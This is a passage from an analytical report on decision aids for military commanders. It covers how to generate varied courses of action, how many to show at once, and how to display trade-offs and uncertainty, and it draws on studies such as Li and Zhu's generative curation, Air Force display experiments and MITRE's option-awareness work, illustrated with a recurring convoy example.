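None of these methods settles how many points of score a given amount of variety is worth. Somebody has to pick a tolerance or a set of weights. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, derive the trade-off from an assumption about what the software doesn't know. They call their method generative curation, and it starts by splitting the desirability of a plan into two parts:

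desirability = Y + U

Y is the part the software can measure, such as the convoy score. U is everything else the commander cares about, such as keeping the south track secret for a later delivery. The commander looks at the whole list and carries out only the plan with the highest total of Y and U. Li and Zhu therefore choose the list whose best plan has the highest expected desirability, regardless of the list's average quality.

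The software can't see U, but it can assume that similar plans have similar values of U. Li and Zhu model U as a Gaussian process, which means that its values follow a normal distribution and that the correlation between two plans depends only on how far apart they are. The expected desirability of the best plan on the list is then at least

average Y + σ × √(1 − ρ) × Eₘ

Here σ is the standard deviation of U, ρ is the average correlation between the U values of the plans on the list, and m is the number of plans. Eₘ is the expected value of the largest of m random draws from a standard normal distribution, so E₁ is 0 and E₃ is 0.846. Replacing the average Y with the highest Y gives an upper limit.

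Suppose U has a standard deviation of 5 points for the convoy plans. Let its correlation be 0.95 among A, B and C, which share a road, and zero among A, D and E, which share very little. The expected desirability of the best plan is then at most 77 + 5 × √0.05 × 0.846, or 77.9, for A, B and C, and at least 75 + 5 × 0.846, or 79.2, for A, D and E. The varied list is therefore better, despite its lower average score. A is on both lists, so a commander who prefers A after seeing everything loses nothing if D and E replace B and C.

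Li and Zhu tested the method on three artificial problems, with 20 options on each list. They measured regret, which is how far the best option on the list fell short of the best option that existed. These are the average figures for the version of their method that ran on all three problems:

| How the options were chosen | Choosing a point on a line | Choosing a point on a plane | Packing a knapsack |
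|---|---|---|---|
| Generative curation | 0.002 | 0.695 | 0.049 |
| Near-optimal options, as far apart as possible | 0.110 | 1.41 | 0.424 |
| Highest measured score only | 0.261 | 1.70 | 0.696 |
| At random | 0.215 | 2.21 | 1.31 |

Variety isn't enough by itself, since the random lists were the most diverse on the first two problems but had the highest regret on the second.

In a more realistic test, the method offered five plans for dividing 78 areas of Atlanta into six police zones with workloads as equal as possible. It had the lowest regret of all the methods when its assumed σ was between 10 and 1,000, so its estimate of how much the score leaves out must be reasonable but can be rough. One of the generated plans that Li and Zhu display closely resembles the one the Atlanta police adopted in 2019, which is encouraging, though a single resemblance is weak evidence.

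These tests all favour the method, because Li and Zhu had no data on what real decision-makers wanted and generated U from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the method assumes. They acknowledge that real preferences may not fit this model. Preferences about military plans might fit it badly, because small changes to a plan can matter a great deal. The hour between A and B could decide whether the convoy meets an enemy patrol. If so, the two plans are much less alike than they look, and the dull top-three list contains more real variety than the formula suggests.

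### What counts as different?

Every method here depends on a measure of difference, and some measures that sound reasonable give poor results. One obvious measure is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of plans. Li and Zhu prove that, when plans differ along a single scale, maximising this sum puts half of them at each end. For example, suppose four plans differ only in when a convoy leaves during a 12-hour window. If two plans have it leave at the start and two at the end, the sum is 576. If the departures are at hours 0, 4, 8 and 12, the sum is only 320. Maximising the sum would therefore produce a list of two plans, each shown twice. The maximin rule avoids this because it maximises the smallest distance between any two plans, which is zero when two are identical.

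Other problems come from how the software describes a plan. Suppose it records the route, departure time and escort, and counts how many of them differ. B then differs from A in one item, and so does a convoy that takes the south track with A's departure time and escort. Any officer would call B the same plan an hour later and the south-track convoy a different plan. GenCOA's measure ignores the order in which crews do their tasks, which can matter a lot in a battle. It also treats two plans as far apart if two identical crews swap their whole task lists, which a commander would see as no change.

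Weighting the items could fix some of this, but the right weights are hard to know in advance. Chang and colleagues had to compare the locations and sizes of the wastewater plants, and thought it would be hard to say how much each factor should count before anyone had seen some alternatives. Schubert and colleagues, whose program groups battalion plans by position and value, still list the best way to group them as an open question.

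Deciding what counts as "different" is partly a judgment about the mission, and programmers often make it without consulting the people who will use the result. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, make this criticism of energy planning, where the modellers' choices determine how the alternatives vary. For a plan to decarbonise a German university campus, they interviewed eleven people from different groups about their objectives, then had the software vary the alternatives along those objectives. This produced 691 alternatives, too many to read, so they scored every one by each person's preferences to find where people agreed and where they didn't. A headquarters could hold shorter interviews of this kind before an operation. The intelligence officer may care most about what a plan reveals to the enemy, and the logistics officer about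 which trucks it ties up.

A simpler solution is to name the differences that matter instead of measuring distances. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) does this for scenario planning, in which analysts prepare an organisation for several possible futures. The analyst names a few factors, called drivers, and two scenarios count as different only if they end differently on at least one driver. One test involved six countries, with a driver for each of the 15 possible pairs showing whether the two were at war. Of the 32,768 possible combinations, only eight could be reached within five events, and the program returned one scenario for each.

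If a staff named the route as the only driver for the convoy, this approach would give one plan each for the north road, the south track, the river and the air. A commander can understand that rule immediately and object to it, which is much harder with a spanning tree. But the approach would hide any difference the staff hadn't named. If C's escort came from an ally that might withdraw it at any moment, a list sorted by route would not show that the escort was a choice.

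### What variety costs

Showing D and E does no harm in Li and Zhu's model, because the decision-maker always recognises the best plan, but a tired commander may not. If the commander picked at random, replacing A, B and C with A, D and E would lower the expected score by 1.7 points, and replacing them with A, E and F would lower it by 4.8. Real commanders do better than chance, so these figures overstate the harm, but they show why a minimum score is useful.

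A minimum score won't exclude a plan that the model has overrated, though, and a search for unusual plans may find more overrated ones. Choosing for variety also puts E, the river convoy, on a list of three even though it ranks fifth, and would do so even if the convoy would miss the ammunition deadline. The aid has to apply hard limits such as that deadline before it looks for variety.

Another objection is that a few very different plans may miss something important between them. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), an energy study, criticizes older methods for this and maps the whole near-optimal region instead. This works because its problem is convex, meaning that any blend of two good designs is also good. Battle plans seldom blend so well. For example, sending half the trucks by road and half by river may be worse than sending them all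 by either route, since each half needs its own escort.

Sometimes a commander wants similar plans. Shir, Chen and colleagues, in *Pareto Landscapes Analyses via Graph-Based Modeling for Interactive Decision-Making*, propose starting from a plan the decision-maker already has in mind and offering small improvements, because people adjust more easily to small changes than to large ones. This suits a commander who thinks of one workable plan and then adjusts it, as Klein's firefighters did. In a separate procedure, Shir and colleagues divide the Pareto front into clusters and pick the strongest options from each. A convoy display could use both ideas by showing A, D and E first, and bringing up B and C only once the commander has settled on the north road and still has to decide the departure time and the escort.

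## How many options should be shown at once?

The most direct evidence on how many options to show comes from two small US Air Force experiments in which people picked one of eight ready-made courses of action. Neither experiment involved commanders, so the case for any particular number also draws on research with data analysts, engineering students and shoppers.

### One, four or eight

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) ran the first experiment. Participants tried to score as many points as possible in a fixed time by completing a series of tasks. Each task had eight possible courses of action, which differed in points, time, fuel and the chance of detection by the enemy. The researchers compared four displays:

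- the option worth the most points
- the four options worth the most points
- four options, each the best on one criterion
- all eight options

The display with a single option was clearly the worst, but none of the other three stood out as the best. The design of the experiment may explain this. Participants could take as long as they liked to drill down (call up details that the main display leaves out), so the main drawback of a small display was the extra time it took. The researchers had also balanced the eight options so that none was clearly right, which made it hard for any display to improve people's choices.

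The third display is a simple way to get variety. For the convoy, it would show the airlift (F), the south track (D) and the river crossing (E), which are the best on timeliness, force preservation and economy respectively. It would leave out A, which has the highest score but isn't the best on any single criterion.

The follow-up experiment added a 30-second limit for each choice and two software agents that ranked the options. Participants knew that the full agent used all four criteria and that the partial agent left out the risk of detection. The participants were twelve employees of an Air Force base, aged 19 to 51.

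For each task, they chose one of eight vehicles. A vehicle could earn 10 to 60 points, take 15 to 45 minutes, use 5 to 22 gallons of fuel and have a 5% to 60% chance of being detected. If the enemy detected it, the task earned no points. Running out of time to choose used up 25 of the 480 simulated minutes in a trial.

The screen showed the agent's top option, its top four or all eight on a parallel coordinates plot, where each option is a line crossing one vertical axis per criterion. Text below the plot always named the agent's first choice. In every condition, participants could choose any of the eight vehicles and hover the mouse to see figures that the plot left out.

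People chose fastest when shown four options. They took about three seconds longer with eight. They took longest when shown only one, because they kept hovering to find out about the other seven, and they also rated this display as the most work. With the partial agent, they scored lower with one option than with four. Scores with four and eight options did not differ significantly.

With the full agent, participants had more vehicles detected when they saw eight options than when they saw one or four. The researchers had expected more detections with the partial agent. They suggest that eight options cluttered the chart, and that people watched the risk more closely when they knew the agent ignored it. Participants may also have accepted more risk for more points. A vehicle worth 50 points with a 40% risk of detection earns 30 on average, about the same as one worth 33 points with a 10%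 risk. Such a trade would be consistent with the similar scores, but participants had been told that avoiding detection mattered as much as scoring.

Seven of the twelve participants preferred seeing four options, which they found less cluttered. Four participants preferred eight options, because they could judge an option by its position among the others without hovering as much. The last participant wanted four options with the full agent and eight with the partial one. In two extra trials without a time limit, participants could switch between displays. They almost never chose the single option, and they chose four options more often with the full agent and eight more often with the partial agent.

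The convoy example shows why a longer list helps when the aid leaves something out. Suppose the aid ignores force preservation and adds only the other two weighted ratings. The top four change from A, B, C and D to A, C, B and F. The list loses the south track (D), the safest plan, and gains the airlift (F), the most dangerous. A list of all six would still include the south track, though the commander would have to know that the aid had ignored losses.

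These results are a weak basis for a rule about commanders. The participants were not commanders, and twelve people is a very small sample for comparing six combinations of agent and display. The tasks had names like "Task 1" and no context, and each option was four numbers, while a real course of action can take minutes to read.

The experiment also compared ways of displaying eight available options, which is different from giving people only one, four or eight to choose from. Showing a single option was slow partly because people wanted to check the agent's advice. Their choices matched its recommendation only 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The researchers note that a single option might work better for someone with several other tasks or even less time.

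### The pull of a single answer

A single option can also pull a person's judgment towards it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person considered two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. They gave an estimate, looked at one or more analyses by an AI agent, and then gave a new estimate.

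For one question, they saw a single analysis, whose result was the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For the other, they saw either all nine or a sample of three, with the lowest, middle and highest results. The researchers measured overreliance by the weight people gave to an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts with an estimate of 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 17 has given that result a weight of 0.7. Showing several analyses lowered the weight by about 0.28 on average, and people's final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent over two minutes longer looking at the analyses and found the task harder. Two extra minutes is reasonable in a planning cell, but it is more than four times the limit for a whole decision in the Air Force experiment.

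People rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific model or variable to change. A commander who sees one convoy plan and a button for requesting others may therefore not know what to ask for.

Going from three analyses to nine reduced overreliance a little further and added a little more effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and suggest a small sample as a compromise. However, only 24 people saw each version, and the uncertainty ranges for all these differences include zero, so nine could be much better than three or slightly worse.

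The single analysis was also deliberately extreme, which probably made the benefit of alternatives look larger. A decision aid would normally show its highest-scoring plan instead, although that plan may be overrated. Estimating a number also differs from choosing a plan, because a commander can't choose a point halfway between the north road and the river.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off with AI advisers. On two of three prediction tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one, and five gave no further benefit. But five opinions on one question are easier to take in than five plans, so the comparison is only a rough one.

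### When more options hurt

The best-known evidence against long lists comes from a grocery store, where the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Of the shoppers who saw 6 jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. Harm from having too many options is called choice overload.

Offering more options does not always do harm. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Some experiments found strong harm and others a strong benefit, and a repeat of the jam study, in a German supermarket, found no harm. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found that offering donors more charities improved both their donations and their experience of giving.

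Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found a significant overall effect of choice overload after accounting for the conditions of each experiment. More options did more harm when the set of options was complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort.

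The two analyses may be compatible. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options, peaks and then falls, and that the location of the peak depends on the circumstances. Most experiments compare only two list sizes. If satisfaction peaks at 10 options in one experiment and 40 in another, going from 6 to 30 could lower satisfaction in the first and raise it in the second, and the average effect could be close to zero. Zhang and Xu expect time limits to move the peak towards fewer options, and familiarity with the options to move it towards more.

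Several of the conditions that make long lists harmful apply to a commander choosing between near-equal plans. In one small experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues review, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from 6, but only when they felt rushed. In other experiments, long lists did harm when each option had many attributes or when people knew they would have to justify their choice. A commander may face all three conditions at once. However, people who know the subject or already have clear preferences tend to benefit from more options.

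Grouping the options also helps. In a study of coffee choices, a longer list lowered satisfaction only when the options were not sorted into categories. Six convoy plans grouped under four route headings might therefore be easier to choose from than six in a plain list.

This research is less useful for choosing between four and eight options. The short lists in Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis had seven options on average, and the long ones had 34. The research gives some reason to avoid showing a hurried commander 30 plans, but eight would count as a short list. Most of the experiments also measured satisfaction or whether people chose anything at all. Those measures are less relevant to a commander, who, unlike a shopper, usually has to act and may be very satisfied with a bad plan.

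In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025), 156 students tried to find the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drone designs. They were less accurate with 8 or 16 designs than with 2. Some of the difference may be because it is harder to guess right among more designs: a random guess would be right 50% of the time with 2, 12.5% with 8 and about 6% with 16. Some may also be due to the design problems, since each number of designs came with a different problem.

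Xu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of designs on screen and mention a figure of about seven from research on working memory. That figure is a doubtful guide here, because people don't have to memorise options that stay in front of them. But they still have to keep track of comparisons, which may become difficult with well under seven options if each plan is complicated.

### Why about three?

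By convention, military staffs usually prepare about three courses of action. One obvious reason is the work each plan takes. Software removes most of that work, but the commander still has to read the plans.

Li and Zhu's formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of what each extra plan is worth. Suppose that all the plans have the same measured score, and that the merits the software can't measure vary independently between plans with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the commander always recognises the best plan, the expected gains are:

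| Plans shown | Expected gain over showing one | Gain from the last plan added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 5.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 6.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 8 | 7.1 points | 0.4 points |

Showing three plans is best if the time spent reading each one does as much harm as losing 1 point, and six is best if it does half as much harm. In practice, the gain from each added plan would usually shrink faster than this calculation assumes, because plans further down a list tend to score lower or resemble earlier ones. Three is therefore a reasonable number under some assumptions, but other assumptions give different numbers.

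The best number also depends on what the commander has already told the aid. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who can either describe what they want in more detail or look through more recommendations. Both take effort. In one version of the model, the recommender draws products at random according to how likely each is to be what the shopper wants, and the best approach is often a mixture of describing and looking. If the designers can tune the recommender to favour what the shopper said, the best approach is to rely on whichever takes less effort.

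The convoy can take four routes, each by day or night, which makes eight options. If the commander rules out the river and air routes, four remain. A short conversation with the commander could therefore be as useful as a longer list of options.

The model probably underestimates the effort commanders would need to search a long list of options. It assumes that search effort grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from 8 to 16 adds no more effort than going from 4 to 8. That may be realistic for headphones, which a shopper can skim, but reading eight more battle plans could take twice as long as reading four more.

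Sometimes the commander has no time to compare plans. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* summarises a US Army technique for use during an operation, in which leaders skip the comparison and look for a timely solution that works. In these cases, as with a recognition-primed decision, showing one plan and a reserve may be enough.

### A default the commander can change

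Showing three or four clearly different plans is a sensible default for a deliberate choice, with the others easy to reach. The evidence against showing only one plan is stronger than the evidence for showing four plans rather than eight, because both Air Force experiments found problems with a single option. No experiment cited here compares three plans with four, so a staff used to three has little reason to change.

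Letting people change the number of options shown also makes sense. Nine of the twelve participants in the second Air Force experiment wanted this ability. When participants could switch displays, they did so 7.5 times per trial on average, and as many as 33 times. They had unlimited time in those trials, so it isn't clear that switching would help under a 30-second limit. A commander could instead choose a default number before the operation and change it only when necessary. The default might be higher for an aid known to leave out an important criterion.

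How people reach the remaining plans also matters. Most participants preferred hovering over a criterion to see all eight vehicles listed from best to worst on it, rather than opening one vehicle at a time. A convoy display could show only A, D and E as lines on the chart and still list all six plans this way. Hovering over force preservation would show D at 90, E at 80, the three north-road plans at 60 to 62, and the airlift at 40.

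## How should trade-offs and uncertainty be drawn?

Suppose the convoy display now shows plans A, D and E. The commander needs to see what each plan gives up compared with the others, and how far its real result could fall below its score. No common chart shows both well, and most charts also leave out the ground the convoy has to cross.

### Five forms of display

| Form | Easy to see | Missing |
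|---|---|---|
| Comparison table: one row per plan, one column per criterion | Exact figures | The overall pattern, once there are many rows |
| Map with a timeline | Where units go, in what order, and what is in their way | How the plan compares with others on cost or losses |
| Pareto scatter plot: one dot per plan, one criterion on each of two axes | How much of one criterion a plan gives up for the other | Any further criteria |
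| Parallel coordinates plot: one line per plan, crossing one axis per criterion | Each plan's strengths and weaknesses on all the criteria | Criteria weights, places and times |
| Box plots: one box per plan, summarising its results in many simulated futures | How much luck could change the result, and how bad it could get | Why the results vary |

A scatter plot can make a good plan look bad by leaving out the criterion on which it does best. If the horizontal axis shows timeliness and the vertical axis shows force preservation, D is at 70 and 90, and E is at 60 and 80. E looks like a plan that nobody should choose, but it scores 95 on economy to D's 65, which neither axis shows. A designer could show economy through the size or colour of the dots, but people judge size and colour less precisely than position.

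A parallel coordinates plot can show all three criteria. A's line starts at 90 on timeliness, drops to 60 on force preservation and rises to 70 on economy. D's line starts at 70, rises to 90 and falls to 65. E's line rises from 60 to 80 to 95. The lines for A and D cross twice, and each crossing marks a trade-off between two neighbouring criteria. But A beats D on both timeliness and economy, which is harder to notice because the force preservation axis is between them. The same plans would also look different if the axes were in another order.

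The plot also gives every axis the same height, although timeliness makes up half of the score. A commander who judges each course of action by the average height of its line would rank E first (78.3), D second (75) and A third (73.3). The weighted scores reverse that order, with A at 77, D at 75 and E at 73. Printing the scores beside the lines would prevent this mistake, but it would also bring back the false precision of a ranked list.

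Little evidence shows which form leads to better choices. *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, which compares four common types of chart, describes the research as limited. One difficulty is knowing which choice was right. In *The Effectiveness of Interactive Visualizations for Multi-Attribute Decision Making with Contextual Data*, an online experiment with 127 people, the right answer was the one option that no other option beat. This makes answers easy to mark, but it wouldn't work for the convoy, because all six plans are on the Pareto front. *From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between exploring information, generating options and choosing one. A chart that is very good for exploring can still do little to help a commander choose.

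### One plan, many futures

Jill Drury and Gary L. Klein of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, and Mark Pfaff of Indiana University have studied how to draw uncertainty. (This Klein is not the Gary Klein who interviewed fire commanders.) They introduced the idea of option awareness. They disagreed with emergency responders who had told them that better situation awareness would be enough to improve decisions.

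Drury, Klein and colleagues, in *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, describe how to build a display for this:

1. List the options, such as sending anywhere from zero to five fire trucks to an explosion.
2. List the conditions that nobody controls, such as the size of the explosion, how many trucks get through the traffic and how long they take.
3. Simulate each option many times, with a different combination of conditions each time.
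4. Give each run a cost. This adds up the expense of sending the trucks, the damage, the casualties and the harm from not having those trucks for the next emergency.
5. Draw a box plot of the costs for each option.

In a box plot, the box covers the middle half of the results, a line across it marks the median, and whiskers extend to the best and worst results. In one example, people are stranded on a second-floor awning. Sending one truck has the lowest median, worst-case and best-case costs, so it's an easy choice.

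Drury and colleagues call an option robust if its results are acceptable across the widest range of plausible futures. The best plan for the most likely conditions may not be robust, because it may do very badly under other conditions.

For the convoy, suppose that a simulation runs each plan 100 times, with these invented results:

| Option | Worst score | Bottom of box | Median | Top of box | Best score | Average |
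|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: north road | 45 | 78 | 81 | 87 | 90 | 77 |
| D: south track by night | 67 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 83 | 75 |
| E: river crossing | 61 | 67 | 73 | 79 | 85 | 73 |

The averages are the same scores as before. The 3-point standard error in the earlier example measured uncertainty in those averages, while the boxes show how much the result could vary around them. A has the highest box but a long whisker that drops to 45. D has a short box with short whiskers. E's box is slightly longer and lower than D's.

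The most robust plan depends on the lowest score the commander will accept. If that threshold is 65, D succeeds in all 100 runs and A and E each succeed in 80, so D is the most robust. If it is 75, A still succeeds in 80 runs but D succeeds in only 60 and E in 40, so A is the most robust. Whoever sets the threshold makes much of the decision, so the display should show the threshold and let the commander change it.

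A box plot can also hide the shape of the results. Suppose A scores between 45 and 53 in the 20 runs where the enemy ambushes it on the north road, and at least 78 in the other 80. The whisker looks the same as it would if the scores tailed off gradually. Plotting every run as a dot would reveal the gap between 53 and 78, but dots can cover one another, so 20 failures with only two different scores might look like two failures.

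*Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) uses a dot plot to compare three options with the same average cost. One option has the lowest best-case cost but the highest worst-case cost, and a second has a lower worst-case cost. A cautious person might choose the second, while someone who knows how to prevent the worst case might reasonably choose the first. A list of average costs would not help either of them choose.

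### What the experiments measured

In 2012, Pfaff, Klein, Drury and colleagues reported four studies of option awareness. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes one of them. Participants decided how many police or fire vehicles to send to each of 40 simulated emergencies, such as fires, riots and burglaries. Some saw only a description of the emergency, while others also saw the likely outcomes of sending each number of vehicles.

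People who saw the outcomes sent the right number 67% of the time. The others did so 42% of the time and tended to send too few. They may have done this because people picture the most likely fire, while much of the expected loss comes from worse ones.

The effect on speed is less clear. Despite its title, the press release reports that the two groups took about the same time, but Drury and colleagues (2013) say that the experiments as a whole showed faster decisions. At the least, people in this study didn't slow down when they had more to look at.

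The press release doesn't explain how the researchers decided which number of vehicles was right. If it was the number that did best in the simulation behind the charts, the result shows that people can read an answer off a chart but often can't work it out from a description. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what happens when the simulation is wrong.

People who saw the outcomes were also much more confident, although they still chose wrongly a third of the time. If they were more confident in their wrong choices too, the display could have made them less likely to check.

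### Trials with emergency staff

At most about a third of the participants in the laboratory studies had worked in emergency response. Those participants did not perform significantly differently from the rest on fairly simple emergencies, but experience is unlikely to make much difference in simple emergencies. Comfort, Colella and colleagues (2013), in *Real-time Decision Making in Urgent Events*, therefore worked with the fire and rescue department of a major international airport.

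They interviewed 22 of its 37 staff over two months and built a scenario with them in which the driver of an aircraft tug falls ill and crashes into the wing of a full plane at the gate. Leaking fuel catches fire, and smoke spreads into the terminal. The response involves six decisions, such as whether to evacuate the passengers, and these decisions combine into 288 options.

The software simulated each option 100 times and drew box plots of the ten best. Users could also build their own response from menus and see its box plot beside those ten. This suits people who make recognition-primed decisions, because they can test the plan they already have in mind. A weakness is that the ten could easily include several options that differ in only one yes-or-no decision, like the three north-road convoys.

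After a demonstration, twelve staff rated statements about the software from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree):

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The box plots were easy to understand once explained | 4.08 |
| I would make more effective decisions with this tool | 3.67 |
| It would be useful for training | 4.92 |
| It would be useful in an emergency operations centre | 4.25 |
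| It would be useful in a large real event | 3.5 |

These are opinions from one department that had helped design the tool, and nobody measured any decisions. Still, the staff were much keener on using it for training than in a real event. Some wanted an "easier-looking graph". Some disliked the sliders for entering how likely each condition was, and one said it is very hard to put a value on such things during an incident. A commander under fire would probably have the same trouble, so a staff officer may need to enter these estimates beforehand.

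The other trial was a week-long exercise in October 2012, in which real emergency managers responded to a simulated radiological attack on a university. Drury and colleagues (2013) gave them a chart for deciding which neighbouring towns and counties to borrow vehicles from. For each possible combination, red squares showed when the vehicles would arrive, and blue dots showed how much the loan would weaken the lenders. In one example, all four ways to borrow eleven fire trucks had the same arrival times, but some would weaken the lenders much more than others.

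The managers normally learned about that burden by phoning their counterparts, and they didn't always phone all of them, so the chart gave them a comparison they had lacked. But some complained of "missing pieces", because the exercise left out some of the systems that normally show them the status of vehicles. Although the managers had been trained, the researchers thought more experience would have improved their performance. The trial's published results are observations and comments, so they can't show whether the chart led to better requests.

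### What makes a plan fail?

A box plot shows that option A sometimes fails, but the commander also needs to know which conditions make it fail. Drury and colleagues divide option awareness into three levels. At the first level, a person sees which options are more robust. At the second, they understand which conditions lead to good or bad results. At the third, they use that understanding to improve an option or create a new one.

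To support the higher levels, the researchers used data mining, which means searching a large set of results for patterns. They simulated many fires and had an expert decide which costs counted as good, moderate or bad. Software then arranged the conditions into a tree of questions, starting with the one that best separated the results. The tree produced rules such as these:

- If two or fewer trucks go, the result is always bad.
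- If the fire is small and more than two trucks go from Station A, the result is always moderate.
- If the fire is small, more than three trucks go from Station B and they arrive in under seven minutes, the result is always good.

The rules show that the better station depends on the traffic, which would be hard to spot in a box plot. But they are easy to misread. When Drury and colleagues summarize the advice for Station B, they change "more than three" trucks to "three or more". A tired officer can make the same mistake, so it would be safer to show the exact number of trucks.

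In their design, the user can mark the bad part of a box to see the conditions behind it, or select a condition to highlight the results it leads to.

For the convoy, the tree would need only one question, whether the enemy ambushes the north road. A scores at most 53 if there is an ambush and averages 84 if there isn't, which is 9 points above D's overall average. The commander could send a drone along the road before the convoy leaves, then use A if the road is clear and D if it isn't. That combination might be better than any of the six plans. Klein's fire commanders dealt with flawed plans in the same way. Real trees will rarely be this simple, and with many conditions and only 100 runs, some of the patterns will be coincidences.

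The evidence for this part of the research is much thinner. Drury and colleagues first presented the idea with mock-ups and a prototype, and by 2013 they had developed a simpler tree display but not yet tested it. *Option Awareness* (2015), a short account by a speaker at a MITRE meeting that year, gives no figures but says the team's experiments showed that such tools can help people understand what affects performance and generate new options.

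### Several criteria at once

A box plot of total scores also has the drawback of combining all the criteria into one number. MITRE has since patented a tool that shows the spread of results separately for each criterion, described in its *Multicriteria Option Comparison Application (MOCA)* (2024). The patent, *Multi-criteria option comparison tool* (2024), uses military courses of action as one example, with criteria such as survivability, capacity and flexibility.

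The right half of the screen has a vertical axis for each criterion, with better results towards the top. Each option appears on each axis as a density plot, a smooth shape that is wider where results are more common. A line joins the option's medians from one axis to the next, so this half also works as a parallel coordinates plot. The left half shows the same results grouped by option.

The user can do several things with this display:

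- Move a marker on any axis to set the lowest acceptable result. Results above it turn green and those below it turn red.
- Drag a criterion to a more important position, which makes its shapes more prominent on both sides.
- Select an option, which dims the others.
- Switch from smooth shapes to individual dots and open any dot for details.
- Remove options or criteria.

The smooth shapes would solve the problem with A's whisker by showing A's ambushes as a separate bulge near the bottom of the force preservation axis. The movable markers also make the choice of threshold visible.

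The starting settings need more care because each marker begins at the median of all the results for that criterion, so about half of the results start out green. If all three convoys were likely to lose most of their trucks, about half of the results for losses would still be green. Adding a much worse fourth plan would shift the median towards worse results and make the other three look better. By default, the tool also ranks the options by robustness, which depends on the markers. A commander should therefore set the markers according to the needs of the mission before looking at the colours.

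The tool also starts with the criteria on which the options differ most. This order helps a commander choose between plans, but a danger that all the plans share would come last, even though it might be the best reason to reject them all.

Separate axes can also make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose a convoy meets each of three requirements in 80% of its runs. It could meet all three in anywhere from 40% to 80% of runs, depending on how often the failures happen in the same runs. If the failures are independent, it meets all three in about 51%. The dot view can highlight the runs that meet every requirement, and a commander should see the percentage of such runs without having to look for it.

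The meaning of a dot can also vary. According to the patent, a dot may represent a possible future, a past case or a more detailed version of the plan. If the dots for the north road are versions A, B and C of the plan, the commander can choose the highest one, but not if they are possible futures. The two charts could look identical, so the screen has to state which kind of spread it shows.

The patent describes the tool's intended benefits but isn't evidence that people choose better with it, so the case for the tool depends mainly on the earlier, simpler experiments.

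### Only the futures in the model

All of these displays get their uncertainty from a simulation. The Swedish battalion program described earlier has a fixed enemy route and looks up a single result for each fight, so a box plot of one of its plans would be a flat line and make the outcome look certain. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same air attack plan did well against one simulated enemy and badly against another. Combining all the enemies in one box would hide that difference, so each enemy needs a separate box.

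The share of runs in which something happens isn't necessarily its probability. The ambush occurs in 20 of A's 100 runs because somebody chose that rate. If the real chance were 40%, A would average 70 and fall behind both D and E. A and D break even when the chance is about 26%, so a fairly small error by the intelligence staff could change which plan is better on average. "A is better unless the chance of an ambush is above about one in four" would be a useful line to print under the chart.

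Drury and colleagues (2013) recommend showing counts instead of probabilities. They cite an experiment in which doctors interpreted diagnostic tests correctly more than four times as often when given counts. A count such as "The enemy ambushed the convoy in 20 of 100 runs" is easy to understand, but it could sound like a record of real events, so the display should make clear that the runs are simulated.

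Rare disasters may not appear in the simulation at all. If something has a 1% chance of happening in each run, there is a 37% chance that it will not happen in any of 100 runs. The end of the lower whisker is therefore only the worst result that the simulation produced.

An enemy also differs from traffic or weather because it can react. If it sees the convoy preparing to use the south track, it may move the ambush there. A simulation that picks the ambush site at random will make D look more robust than it is. Drury, Klein and colleagues tested their method on emergencies, where this problem hardly arises. That difference is probably the biggest reason to be cautious about applying their results to war.

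Somebody also has to build the model in advance. The airport's model took two months of interviews, and Comfort and colleagues acknowledge that it applies directly only to that one scenario. The emergency staff thought this work would be worthwhile for places such as chemical plants, where the hazards are well known and a fire would be very dangerous. A headquarters could build such a model for a base it expects to resupply many times. For an unexpected mission, it would have to rely on a more general simulation that leaves more out.

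### Keeping the map in view

None of these charts shows where the north road narrows or when the convoy would reach that point. A map can, but it makes comparing several plans much harder. Fouse, Marshall and colleagues (2022) tested this trade-off in *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning*. They used LADON, software that the companies STR and Aptima developed for DARPA to plan missions that use commercial ships. For example, a drone might take off from one ship, fly a surveillance mission and land on another ship.

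LADON searches through shipping schedules and returns a set of Pareto-optimal plans, which users can view in two ways. The List View shows more figures for each plan, along with a map and the ships and equipment involved. The Model View lines up the same figures across several plans, which makes them quicker to scan.

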